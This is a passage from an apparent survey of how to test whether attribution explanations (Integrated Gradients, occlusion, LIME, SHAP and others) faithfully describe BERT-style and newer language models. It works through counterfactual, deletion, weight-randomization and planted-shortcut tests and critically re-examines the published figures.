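| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 92.0 | 70.7 |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 50.8 |
| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 82.5 | 39.2 |
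| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 74.0 | 35.8 |
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 67.2 | 29.4 |

Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that most of the models probably follow the expected strategy for comparison but not for coreference.

The comparison result is strong evidence that the larger models use the comparison word. These questions name two candidates, so a model that ignored the word would give the same answer to both versions and be right about only one. Its two scores would add up to about 100. RoBERTa-large's scores add up to 198.3, so it must have answered nearly every pair correctly. BERT-small's scores add up to only 113.5, so it may have ignored the word most of the time.

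The coreference result is harder to interpret. In the Górecki example, the edited passage introduces Mike Wazowski in one sentence and says in the next that "he" had an aunt in Auschwitz. A model could answer correctly by choosing the nearest person's name before "aunt", without resolving the pronoun. Following the new sentence about Wazowski with "I had an aunt in Auschwitz" would expose this shortcut, because the answer would be Górecki but the nearest name would be Wazowski.

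Failure on an edited passage is also ambiguous, because the inserted sentences can be odd, which may cause errors unrelated to pronouns. RoBERTa-large scored 92.0 on the original passages and only 82.1 on the full set of coreference questions, so the originals were not unusually hard. It still scored 70.7 after the edits. The conclusion that the models don't follow the expected steps therefore fits the smaller BERT models much better than RoBERTa-large.

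### Comparison words absent from training

Under Definition 1, a model that has the skill should also handle unfamiliar wording. The training questions contained both members of pairs such as "younger" and "older", so a model could have learned each word separately. Ray Choudhury and colleagues therefore also tested the models on opposites that were not in the training data. RoBERTa-large's score fell to 77.2. BERT-large scored 68.7, BERT-medium 64.4, BERT-base 58.1 and BERT-small 57.1.

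Lengthening the passages had much less effect. Given full paragraphs instead of only the necessary sentences, RoBERTa-large scored 98.7 on the original questions, 96.4 with familiar opposites and 74.8 with unfamiliar ones. The researchers conclude that the models memorize particular words instead of learning comparison as a general skill.

The size of this drop is doubtful because some of the replacements are not opposites. The appendix pairs both "first" and "earlier" with "less recently", which means the same thing. If the researchers reversed the expected answer for these questions, they marked correct answers as wrong. "Less recently" is also an unusual way to ask about a release date. The score of 77.2 may therefore understate how well RoBERTa-large handles new comparison words. BERT-small also did better with unfamiliar opposites than with familiar ones (57.1 against 45.3), which is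 odd if the unfamiliar words only made the task harder.

### Could simple rules answer the coreference questions?

If the models weren't resolving pronouns, they must have had some other way to get most of the original questions right. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested a simple rule that selects the sentence that best matches the question, then picks a name of the right type from it, such as a person for "who". They tried four ways to select the sentence: counting the words it shares with the question, finding the longest sequence of words the two have in common, comparing their sentence embeddings, and taking the first sentence of the passage. A fine-tuned model predicted the type of answer with 85.7% accuracy.

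The best version counted shared words and scored 21.5, far below BERT-small's 51, so even BERT-small must use a better strategy or combine several rules. We can't tell from this comparison whether a model used this rule on the questions where it works. The strategies of weak models may also be hard for people to recognise.

More flexible shortcuts do much better. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained reading models on incomplete versions of the same dataset and counted how many questions they could still answer:

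- A model trained on only the sentence most similar to the question answered 50.7%.
- A model trained on questions reduced to their question word, such as "who", answered 23.0%.
- A model trained on passages without any question answered 21.5%.

One of their example questions asks for the first name of the person who wants to quit their job. The passage says that "Frankie calls up his employers to tell them he wants to quit the job", so a model can find the answer by matching words. The 50.7% figure somewhat overstates the use of shortcuts, since a pronoun and the name it refers to can appear in the same sentence. But when Wu and colleagues ran the same test on questions made from an ordinary coreference dataset, the figure was only 9.9%.

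Wu and colleagues then had a student write 200 new questions about passages from the same dataset. Each question linked an expression such as "it" to a more informative one in another sentence. The leading reading models of the time scored 13 to 18 points lower on these questions than on the originals. This supports the conclusion from the edited passages, because these passages were unchanged, so strange inserted sentences can't explain the drop.

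### Do the scores favour the expected words?

For the second kind of explanation, Ray Choudhury and colleagues divided some of the words in each example into a positive group, which the expected reasoning step needs, and a negative group, which it doesn't.

In the comparison test, the positive group is the comparison word or phrase in the question. The negative group is the rest of the question, except for verbs and the things being compared. For "Which film came out earlier, *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu*?", the test is roughly whether "earlier" scores higher than words like "which", "film" and "or".

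For coreference, the positive group is every mention of the relevant person in the passage, and the negative group is the rest of the passage, except words that also occur in the question. If the passage says that Barack Obama was president and that "he" was born in Hawaii, and the question is who was born there, the positive group contains "Barack Obama" and "he". The test is easier to pass by accident because "Barack Obama" is also the answer, and those words may score highly however the model chose it.

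An attribution method meets the expectation for an example if the positive group has a significantly higher average score than the negative group (one-tailed *t*-test, 5% level). The alignment score is the percentage of examples in which the attribution method agrees with the counterfactual test that the model used the expected words. The table shows the alignment scores for Integrated Gradients (IG) and occlusion, both with the mask token as the baseline.

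| Model | Comparison, IG | Comparison, occlusion | Coreference, IG | Coreference, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 33.8 | 67.0 | 33.3 | 69.7 |
| BERT-large | 34.1 | 65.9 | 12.5 | 58.3 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 | 69.0 | 21.4 | 42.9 |
| BERT-medium | 82.2 | 42.0 | 81.8 | 36.4 |
| BERT-small | 86.3 | 16.3 | 83.3 | 33.3 |

For BERT-small on comparison, Integrated Gradients agreed with the counterfactual test in 86.3% of examples, while occlusion agreed in 16.3%. A researcher who had used only Integrated Gradients would conclude that BERT-small, the smallest and least accurate model, relied most on the comparison word, whereas one who had used only occlusion would conclude that it relied on the word least.

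The two methods rank the models in roughly opposite orders. For coreference, the rank correlation between them is −0.7, and occlusion ranks the five models in the same order as their F1 scores. The correlation is weaker for comparison, at −0.4, and BERT-base scores highly with both methods.

### Two readings of the conflict

Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients may not reflect how the models reason. Occlusion would then be the better method, because it gives higher alignment scores to the larger models, which also do better on the edited questions.

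But occlusion doesn't match the counterfactual results closely either. BERT-medium scored 97.4 on the original comparison questions and 96.5 on the edited ones, so it must have answered both questions correctly in more than nine in ten pairs. Changing the comparison word changed its answer in all of those pairs, yet occlusion's alignment score is only 42.0. Integrated Gradients' alignment score for RoBERTa-large is only 33.8, although that model answered nearly every pair correctly. Both methods therefore often failed to single out a word that the model demonstrably used.

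The *t*-test may be part of the problem. The positive group for comparison is often a single word, and it is hard to show that one word scores significantly higher than a handful of others. But the test can't be the whole explanation, because Integrated Gradients passed it in more than 80% of examples for the three smaller models.

The choice of output to explain may matter too. The researchers explained the score for the first word of the answer, without subtracting the score for the other film. Words like "which" and "film" may help the model look for a film, while "earlier" helps it choose between the two. A contrastive score like the one Yin and Neubig used for verbs would separate these effects. Without one, Integrated Gradients could be faithful to RoBERTa-large and still rank "earlier" below other words in the question.

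The researchers' other suggestion is that Integrated Gradients is faithful and that attention to the comparison word can be a bad sign. BERT-small gave exactly the right answer to 87% of the original questions with "earlier", "first" or "older", but to only 28% of the rest. Those three words are 2.1 times as frequent in the training data as all other comparison words combined. BERT-small may therefore depend on a few familiar words without having learned to compare.

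BERT-small's figures also fit a simpler strategy of usually choosing the earlier date. The earlier date is the correct answer to questions with "earlier", "first" or "older", so a model that always chose it would get 100% on these questions and 0% on the others. If BERT-small's wrong answers were mostly the other candidate, it chose the earlier date in 87% of these questions and about 72% of the others. The comparison word would then have had only a small influence on its choices, so the familiar words would explain its behaviour poorly.

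This preference could also explain the conflict between the methods. Suppose BERT-small still favours the earlier date when a mask token replaces "earlier". Occlusion will then give "earlier" a low score, because masking it barely changes the output. Replacing it with "later" might still reverse the answer. Integrated Gradients could give "earlier" a high score here, because the L2 norm ignores signs and so counts even effects that cancel out. Researchers could test this by masking the comparison word and recording which candidate the model chooses.

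### Agreement as evidence of faithfulness

Two explanation methods can agree because they have the same bias, so agreement does not establish that both are faithful. They can also disagree while both correctly describe a model, as occlusion and Shapley values do in the "keys" example. Masking a word and replacing it with its opposite are different changes, and a faithful method may measure the effect of only one of them.

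The alignment score can also reward a method whose scores don't depend on the model. A method that always gave comparison words high scores because they are rarer than "which" or "or" would agree with the counterfactual test every time the model answered both versions correctly, and would get a nearly perfect alignment score for RoBERTa-large. To expose such a method, the test would have to penalize high scores for the comparison word in examples where the model did not use that word.

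Unlike an attribution score, the counterfactual result is evidence about the model that does not depend on an explanation method being faithful. If changing "earlier" to "later" changes the model's answer, the word affects the answer. When an attribution method misses the word in such a case, there is reason to doubt either the method or how the researchers set it up.

The coreference alignment scores may also rest on very few examples. Ray Choudhury and colleagues edited 100 passages, and with 100 examples every score would be a whole percentage, but none of the ten is. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the numbers behind them. For each model, the smallest number of examples that fits both scores is:

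| Model | Smallest number | IG | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 33 | 11 | 23 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 3 | 14 |
| BERT-base | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| BERT-medium | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| BERT-small | 6 | 5 | 2 |

These numbers are inferred from the percentages, and multiples of them would fit equally well. They are lower for models that perform worse, which suggests that the score covers only passages that a model answered correctly both before and after the edit. If so, 66, 48 and 28 are plausible for the three largest models, since they are multiples of the smallest numbers and lie below the models' F1 scores on the edited passages. BERT-small could have had at most 24.

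If BERT-small's score of 83.3 represents five examples out of six, the 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 97%. If it represents 20 out of 24, the interval is about 64% to 93%. The ranking of the models on coreference is therefore much less certain than the decimal places make it look. The comparison scores probably rest on more examples, because the researchers could swap the comparison words automatically.

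### Predicting behaviour from attribution scores

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, used edited inputs to judge attribution methods. They asked whether someone who sees only the attribution scores for the original question can predict whether the model's answer will change after an edit.

One of their questions from HotpotQA asks whether two films are both documentaries. A RoBERTa model correctly answered "yes", and Integrated Gradients gave high scores to both occurrences of "documentary" in the passage. The model still answered "yes" when the researchers replaced either or both occurrences with "romance", even though a reader would naturally infer from the scores that it had compared the two.

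They repeated this test on 50 yes-or-no questions. For each question, they edited the compared properties to make a set of four versions and recorded whether the model's answer ever changed. They added up the attribution scores of the property words in the original version and predicted a change if the total was above a threshold. This test avoids the main weakness of the alignment score because the model's answer changed in about half of the sets, so a method that always favoured the property words would do little better than chance.

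Another 50 questions, called bridge questions, require the model to identify one thing before it can find another. One asks which football award the father of Kasper Schmeichel won in 1992. Ye and colleagues added misleading sentences, such as one saying that Robert Lewandowski was voted the World's Best Striker in 1992. The correct answer stays the same, but a model that ignores "the father of Kasper Schmeichel" may switch to the award in the added sentence. For bridge questions, they predicted a switch when the main part of the question had a large share of the question's total score.

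They also used 276 SQuAD questions with misleading sentences from an earlier study. The table shows how often the best threshold for each method gave the right prediction.

| Basis for prediction | Yes-or-no | Bridge | Misleading SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common outcome | 52.0% | 56.0% | 52.1% |
| Model's confidence | 64.0% | 66.0% | 58.3% |
| LIME | 72.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| SHAP | 72.0% | 76.0% | 65.9% |
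| Integrated Gradients | 72.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| Archipelago | 56.0% | 62.0% | 58.6% |
| Attention attribution | 66.0% | 72.0% | 69.4% |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84.0% | 78.0% | 70.0% |

Attention attribution applies Integrated Gradients to the attention weights between pairs of words. It changes the weights in every layer at once, although the weights in later layers depend on earlier ones. Ye and colleagues' layer-wise version changes one layer at a time while the model computes the others as usual. The layer-wise version was the best method in all three tests by this measure. For the documentary question, it correctly indicated that the word "documentary" did not matter.

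The result for yes-or-no questions fits the expectation that scores for pairs of words are more useful when the skill involves a relation between words. This doesn't hold for every pairwise method, since Archipelago did worse on these questions than all the single-word methods in the table. The lead is also small in absolute terms. On 50 questions, 84% against 72% is a difference of six questions, and 78% against 76% on the bridge questions is a difference of one. Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to give the highest accuracy on the same examples, so a user who had to set one in advance would probably do worse.

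None of these methods could show how paragraph order affected the model's answers. Changing the order often changed the answer, and Ye and colleagues suspect that the model had learned where in the text answers usually occur. A score for a word or pair of words doesn't show that the model would have ignored the same words in another position.

### Newer models

BERT dates from 2018 and RoBERTa from 2019, and newer models answer many of these questions easily. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) examined the written reasoning of several models on questions that combine a comparison with an extra step, such as which of two films has the older director. Every model, including those with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, got all the steps right in 94 to 100% of cases. Most of these questions came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the two sources of Ray Choudhury and colleagues' comparison questions. *Hop,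 Skip, and Overthink* suggests that models may solve them by recognising familiar patterns, the same worry that prompted the earlier experiments.

In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) asked models to break such questions into smaller ones and state which answers depend on which others. Llama-3.1-70B recovered 97.6% of the correct dependencies for comparison questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. Liu and colleagues treat the stated dependencies as text the model wrote rather than a record of its internal reasoning, so the result doesn't establish how the model made the comparison.

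Reversing a comparison can still expose inconsistency in some models from this period. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether Deir Huwayt is south of Qabu Shamsiyah, then asked again with the places swapped. The model was right in eight of ten attempts at one version and three of ten at the other. In the seven wrong attempts, its written reasoning was correct until the final "yes" or "no". Because the model has no passage to read, this question tests its knowledge as well as its ability to compare.

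Coreference results depend heavily on the task. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 0.97 on a test where the correct translation depends on what a pronoun refers to. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) compared a prompted Llama 3.1 70B with a system trained for coreference. Llama was more accurate on most sets of puzzle-like sentences written to test pronouns, but less accurate on pronouns in ordinary text.

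Marking all the expressions in a document that refer to the same thing is a more demanding task. The best system in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026) scored 77.1, and the best system based on a large language model scored 74.3 after fine-tuning. A leading commercial model given only a prompt and examples scored 46.2. That score partly reflects the difficulty of following detailed annotation rules from a prompt, so it doesn't mean the model would misread the Górecki passage.

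Correct answers also remain an unreliable guide to how a model reads. *SCOP* (2025) asked language models to answer questions and identify the sentences that support each answer. The models sometimes answered correctly but chose the wrong sentences. GPT-4o did this more than seven times as often on questions that require inference as on questions that only require finding a statement in the text.

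Nobody appears to have repeated Ray Choudhury and colleagues' full design on current models, with attribution scores and targeted edits for the same coreference and comparison questions. The closest study, Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 1,204 pairs of SQuAD questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. GPT-5-mini predicted a model's answer to the second question, with or without an explanation of that model's answer to the first. Like Ye and colleagues, Hong and Roth judged an explanation by whether it improved the predictions.

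Naming the word with the highest attribution score changed the share of exactly correct predictions by only −1.1 to +0.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the highest-scoring sentence raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points. A whole sentence gives the predictor much more information about the passage than a single word does, so this difference doesn't mean the word scores were less faithful.

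The models' own step-by-step reasoning raised prediction accuracy the most, by 18.4 to 24.0 points. But Llama's reasoning also improved predictions about the other two models, by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. About three quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage that would help predict any competent reader's answers. The second question in each pair is also about something else in the passage, while the edits to "earlier" and to Górecki's aunt each target one operation. Hong and Roth's results therefore can't show whether attribution scores would reveal how a newer model compares dates or resolves a pronoun.

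## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is faithful?

Conflicts like the one between Integrated Gradients and occlusion are common. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows how four methods explain one BERT prediction about a film review. The gradient norm gives the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word, gradient times input and LIME give it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients puts it in the middle. A developer checking whether the classifier relies on people's names would get three different answers.

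For a real model, researchers have no known correct explanation to check against, so they look for indirect evidence of faithfulness. They compare explanation methods with each other, delete words from the input, randomize the model's weights, or train a model on data with a known shortcut.

### How much do methods disagree?

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared complete rankings of words. They used DistilBERT and a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads text in both directions), and explained 500 test examples for each of three training runs. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

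The table shows results for film reviews and for SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are fast approximations of Shapley values, based on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively.

| Pair of methods | DistilBERT, reviews | DistilBERT, SNLI | BiLSTM, reviews | BiLSTM, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
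| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

For DistilBERT on film reviews, LIME and Integrated Gradients agree on the order of only about 55% of word pairs, where chance would give 50%. Different definitions of importance could explain some of this disagreement, but not the low agreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which are supposed to estimate the same quantity. At least one of those two probably estimates it poorly.

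A low τ can also exaggerate how much the methods disagree. In one of Neely and colleagues' examples, nearly all the methods highlight the word "technically", but the average τ is 0.01. Most words in a text barely matter, but τ gives their order as much weight as the order of the important ones. Someone testing subject-verb agreement may need to know only whether "keys" ranks above "cabinet".

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) propose measuring how well two explanation methods agree on words the user chooses, for example by counting how many pairs of those words both methods rank in the same order. They also compared the 11 words that each method scored highest for an LSTM that sorts news articles by topic. Plain gradients and gradient times input shared 61% of these words, which was one of the better results. For most pairs of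 methods, fewer than 10% of the top words had the same rank in both lists. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often run into such disagreements. In a later survey, 86% of the answers about how to resolve them were either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing.

Two methods might select different words from the same phrase. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, tested this with six methods on a DistilBERT model for natural language inference. On their scale, 0.5 means two methods select no words in common, and 1 means they select the same words. Average agreement was 0.61 for single words and 0.69 for short phrases such as "the ships". Random selections gave 0.54 and 0.57, so the gain over chance seems larger for phrases.

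That gain depends on which random baseline is used. The values of 0.54 and 0.57 are calculated as if each method selected four words, but the agreement scores come from a rule that lets the number vary and selects about seven for two of the methods. The paper also reports baselines made by shuffling each method's scores and applying the same rule. These average about 0.58 for words and 0.66 for phrases, so the methods beat chance by only about 0.03 in both cases. Methods seem to agree more on phrases mainly because chance agreement is higher for phrases.

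The methods differ systematically in which word of a phrase they pick. When a phrase consisted of a determiner and a noun, plain gradients picked the noun 99% of the time, while gradient times input picked the determiner in almost half of those cases. Counting the whole phrase as a match hides this difference. That may be harmless for studying whether one sentence contradicts another, but a researcher studying agreement needs to know whether the model used "keys" or "the", since only "keys" is marked as plural.

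Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens suggest that agreement between methods that work differently is some evidence of faithfulness, just as a scientific finding is more credible when separate experiments confirm it. Neely and colleagues reject agreement as a test because several rankings may describe a model equally well. They advise checking explanations against human intuition, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

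### Explaining models that have learned nothing

If a model's training data contain no useful signal, an explanation method that keeps picking the same words or positions must be doing so for some other reason. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) created such data by giving random labels to artificial texts of 20 tokens, so no word or position could help to predict a label. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another contained only full stops and commas, and a third put a set of different punctuation marks in random order.

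The researchers fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, ten times each with different random seeds. As expected, the models predicted the labels no better than chance. The researchers then applied six explanation methods and recorded which token got the highest score in each test text. If a method had no preference for any position, each of the 20 positions should get the highest score equally often. They measured how far the results were from this even distribution with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

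| Method | Position, stops and commas, BERT | Position, stops and commas, ModernBERT | Position, mixed punctuation, ModernBERT | Type of token, mixed punctuation, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
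| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Plain gradients had the strongest position preference in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, they heavily favoured the start of the text. In the sixth combination, ModernBERT on mixed punctuation, they had almost no position preference but strongly favoured certain punctuation marks.

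These preferences may come from the model rather than the methods. Pre-training may have left a model more sensitive to the first token whatever the task, and a faithful method would show that. Fine-tuning ten times doesn't rule this out, because all ten runs start from the same pre-trained weights. Kamp, Bakker and Blok therefore also compared the methods on the same models. If a preference came only from the model, all the methods should show it equally, and they don't. So the choice of method contributes to the preferences, but the comparison can't show which method is right, because the methods measure different things.

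The preferences were weaker in models that had learned a task. The researchers took groups of three sentences that either all express a cause or all don't, and put each group in every possible order. Both models classified these texts almost perfectly. If position didn't matter, the top word would fall in each of the three positions a third of the time. For BERT, it fell slightly more often in the last sentence, and the distances for ModernBERT were between 0.01 and 0.11. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because this test has three positions instead of 20.

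An explanation method that tends to give early words high scores is a problem for tests of agreement because English subjects usually come early. It would often score "keys" above "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet", regardless of which word the model relied on. Researchers can check for this by adding words at the front, as in "Yesterday in the office the keys to the cabinet", and seeing whether "keys" still gets the highest score.

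### Deleting the important words

The most common test of faithfulness removes words and measures the change in the output. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed two measures that many later papers use, though they called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. Let *m*(*x*)ⱼ be the probability the model gives to its predicted answer *j*, and let *r* be the words the explanation selects.

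comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*x* without *r*)ⱼ

sufficiency = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*r* alone)ⱼ

High comprehensiveness means that the model becomes much less confident without the selected words. Sufficiency near zero means that the selected words alone make the model about as confident as the full text does. (Kamp, Bakker and Blok describe the two measures the other way round in their prose, but their formulas match these.)

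In the "keys" example, suppose that "are" and "is" are the only options and that we remove only nouns. The probability of "are" is 0.88 with both nouns, 0.95 with only "keys" and 0.18 with only "cabinet". If the explanation selects "keys", comprehensiveness is 0.88 − 0.18 = 0.70 and sufficiency is 0.88 − 0.95 = −0.07. If it selects "cabinet", comprehensiveness is −0.07 and sufficiency is 0.70. "Keys" therefore scores better on both measures.

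For a single word, comprehensiveness is the word's occlusion score, calculated on probabilities. If the test removes words the same way occlusion does, the word that occlusion ranks highest will always get the best possible result. Comprehensiveness therefore can't independently support occlusion, and it disadvantages methods that define importance differently.

Neither measure revealed the preferences in the random-label experiment. On mixed punctuation, comprehensiveness was at most 0.01 for every method, and sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00. Plain gradients, which had the strongest preferences, scored 0.00 on both. A sufficiency of zero normally counts as perfect, but here it meant only that the models' output hardly changed whatever the researchers removed. The scores were accurate in that respect, but they couldn't distinguish a method that keeps picking the first token from one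 that doesn't.

A related problem can affect even models that work well, if one of the answers acts as a default. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) found that comprehensiveness in natural language inference was lower for neutral pairs, in which neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, than for contradictions. This is probably because a neutral pair usually stays neutral when some of its words are removed.

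A model can also have a default grammatical number. If it prefers "is" when there is no noun, replacing "key" with "keys" is a clearer test than removing "key".

Deleting words, like using an unfamiliar baseline input, may also change the output just because the text is strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal discuss this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). They note that evaluations usually delete words or replace them with a fixed value, and argue for altered inputs that resemble what the model has seen.

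Deletion is especially awkward for testing grammar. Deleting "keys" from "The keys to the cabinet" leaves no proper subject, so there is no correct verb form to predict. If the probability of "are" falls, the cause may be the loss of a noun the model relied on, or it may be that the sentence is now broken.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper by the company Guide Labs about its own model, sets two formal requirements for faithful scores. The scores must predict the effects of an intervention to within a chosen tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the altered input. Occlusion automatically meets the first requirement, because a word's score is the effect of removing that word, but whether it meets the second depends on the model.

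### Does the explanation beat random words?

Removing almost any words from a text can lower a model's confidence, so a fall in confidence means little without a comparison. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each explanation with random selections of the same size, and also vary the way of removing words. They keep the 20% of words with the highest scores. They then either delete the rest or replace them with random words from other texts, and measure how much of the original prediction survives:

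retention = [*s*(kept words) − *s*(empty input)] / [*s*(full input) − *s*(empty input)]

Here *s* is the model's score for its prediction. They repeat this with 50 random selections of words. The win rate is the share of these selections that the explanation beats, so an explanation no better than chance gets about 50%.

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive and gives an empty text 0.50. The explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Removing the other words gives a score of 0.72, a retention of 0.79 and a win rate of 92%. Replacing them with random words gives a score of 0.61, a retention of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

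Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights and gradients on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. Whether an explanation appeared faithful sometimes depended on how they removed words from the text. For Llama 3.2's attention weights on natural language inference, the win rate was 86% with deletion and 43% with random replacements. For Qwen 2.5, it was 77% and 78%. In 5 of 28 comparisons for attention weights, changing the procedure moved the win rate across 55%, the level they treat as positive evidence. Masking produced an even lower win rate on GPT-2, which has no mask token from pre-training. For its attention weights on film reviews, the win rate was 13% with masking and 60% with deletion.

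With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had a win rate below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations anti-faithful, but only two had win rates below 40%, so most were close to chance. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which in these cases tended to give the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. This fits the position preference that Kamp, Bakker and Blok found.

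Comparing against random selections often changes the conclusion. In 49 of 120 tests on models' written reasoning, comprehensiveness was above 0.5 but the win rate was below 55%. Basu and Chakraborty chose the 0.5 threshold themselves, so the exact count means little, but random selections in these cases often lowered the models' confidence just as much.

Random replacements don't produce natural text either. In the film example, the model receives "gorgeous a seductive an". In an agreement test, a replacement noun might look like a new subject.

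Another difficulty is that short sentences limit the win rate. One fifth of "The keys to the cabinet" is a single word, so a random selection will pick the same word as the explanation a fifth of the time. Even a perfect explanation would then have an average win rate of at most 80%.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two procedures and treating any difference between their results as uncertainty about the explanation. For tests of grammar, one procedure could be a substitution that keeps the sentence intact, such as replacing "keys" with "key".

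### Scrambling the model

Researchers can also test explanations by changing the model instead of the text. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replace a trained model's weights with random ones and compare the explanations before and after. They randomize the whole model at once, one layer after another until every layer is random, or only a single layer. In the model *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, for example, the gradient gives the two inputs the scores *w*₁ and *w*₂, so changing the weights changes the scores. If a method's scores stay much the same after the weights are randomized, they can't reflect what the model learned.

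A second test compares a network's explanations with those for the same network trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that the scores from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, both developed for image classifiers, did not depend on the model's weights or training data.

In later work on images, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the results depend on how the random weights are chosen. Random weights may make the network less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the task and the images. For example, a trained network and a random one might both respond to the outline of the only object in a picture. The researchers therefore put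 several objects in each picture and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Guided Backpropagation passed the test with this design.

Passing a weight-randomization test is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a method that produced different noise for every set of weights would also pass. Randomizing the weights also destroys everything the model has learned, including its grammar and vocabulary, so a change in the scores can't be linked to any one skill.

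The pictures with several objects suggest a more specific test for language. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same sentences, one to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural and the other to identify the topic. For "The keys to the cabinet", a good method should give the two nouns very different scores in the copy that predicts verbs, because one noun suggests a plural verb and the other a singular one. That reason does not apply to the copy that identifies topics. If the scores looked the same for both copies, they would be poor evidence about agreement.

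### Planting a known shortcut

Bastings and colleagues create the answer key that real models lack. They insert invented tokens into ordinary texts and let these tokens determine the label, so they know which words a successful model must use. They worked with film reviews and with Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and made each dataset 20% larger by adding such texts. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

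- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- Two tokens are both present, and their order determines the label.

They trained BERT and a bidirectional LSTM on the mixed data. On new texts with the shortcut, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in these texts indicated the label. A good attribution method should therefore rank the shortcut tokens at the top.

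Some of the most popular settings did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that earlier work had judged too simplistic did very well on BERT. Details such as the baseline input or the choice between raw scores and probabilities could also make a large difference.

The shortcut based on order is the closest to a grammatical rule. For example, the two tokens mean a negative review in one order and a positive review in the other. But a method is counted as fully correct if it ranks both tokens at the top, even if it gives them the same scores in both orders. Someone who saw only those scores couldn't tell that order mattered. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted words.

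The answer key is also less certain for this shortcut. Every test text with the shortcut contains both tokens, so a model could classify all of these texts correctly by following whichever token comes first. Its output might then not depend on the other token, and a faithful method would lose marks for giving that token a low score. Bastings and colleagues also inserted single shortcut tokens into some ordinary training texts, without changing the labels, to make the model less likely to treat the artificial texts differently from the rest. These insertions may also teach the model that one token isn't enough, but the accuracy on the test texts doesn't confirm this.

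Success on a planted shortcut is only modest evidence that a method will work for grammar. An invented token that always determines the label is an unusually simple signal. The model also learns it during fine-tuning, whereas it learns agreement during pre-training and may have several cues for it in the same sentence. Networks trained on formal languages raise the same difficulty, since success on a known rule may not carry over to English. Failure is more informative, because if a method misses a single token that decides the answer, a researcher has little reason to trust it to find the subject of a sentence.

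### Agreement between methods and causal effects

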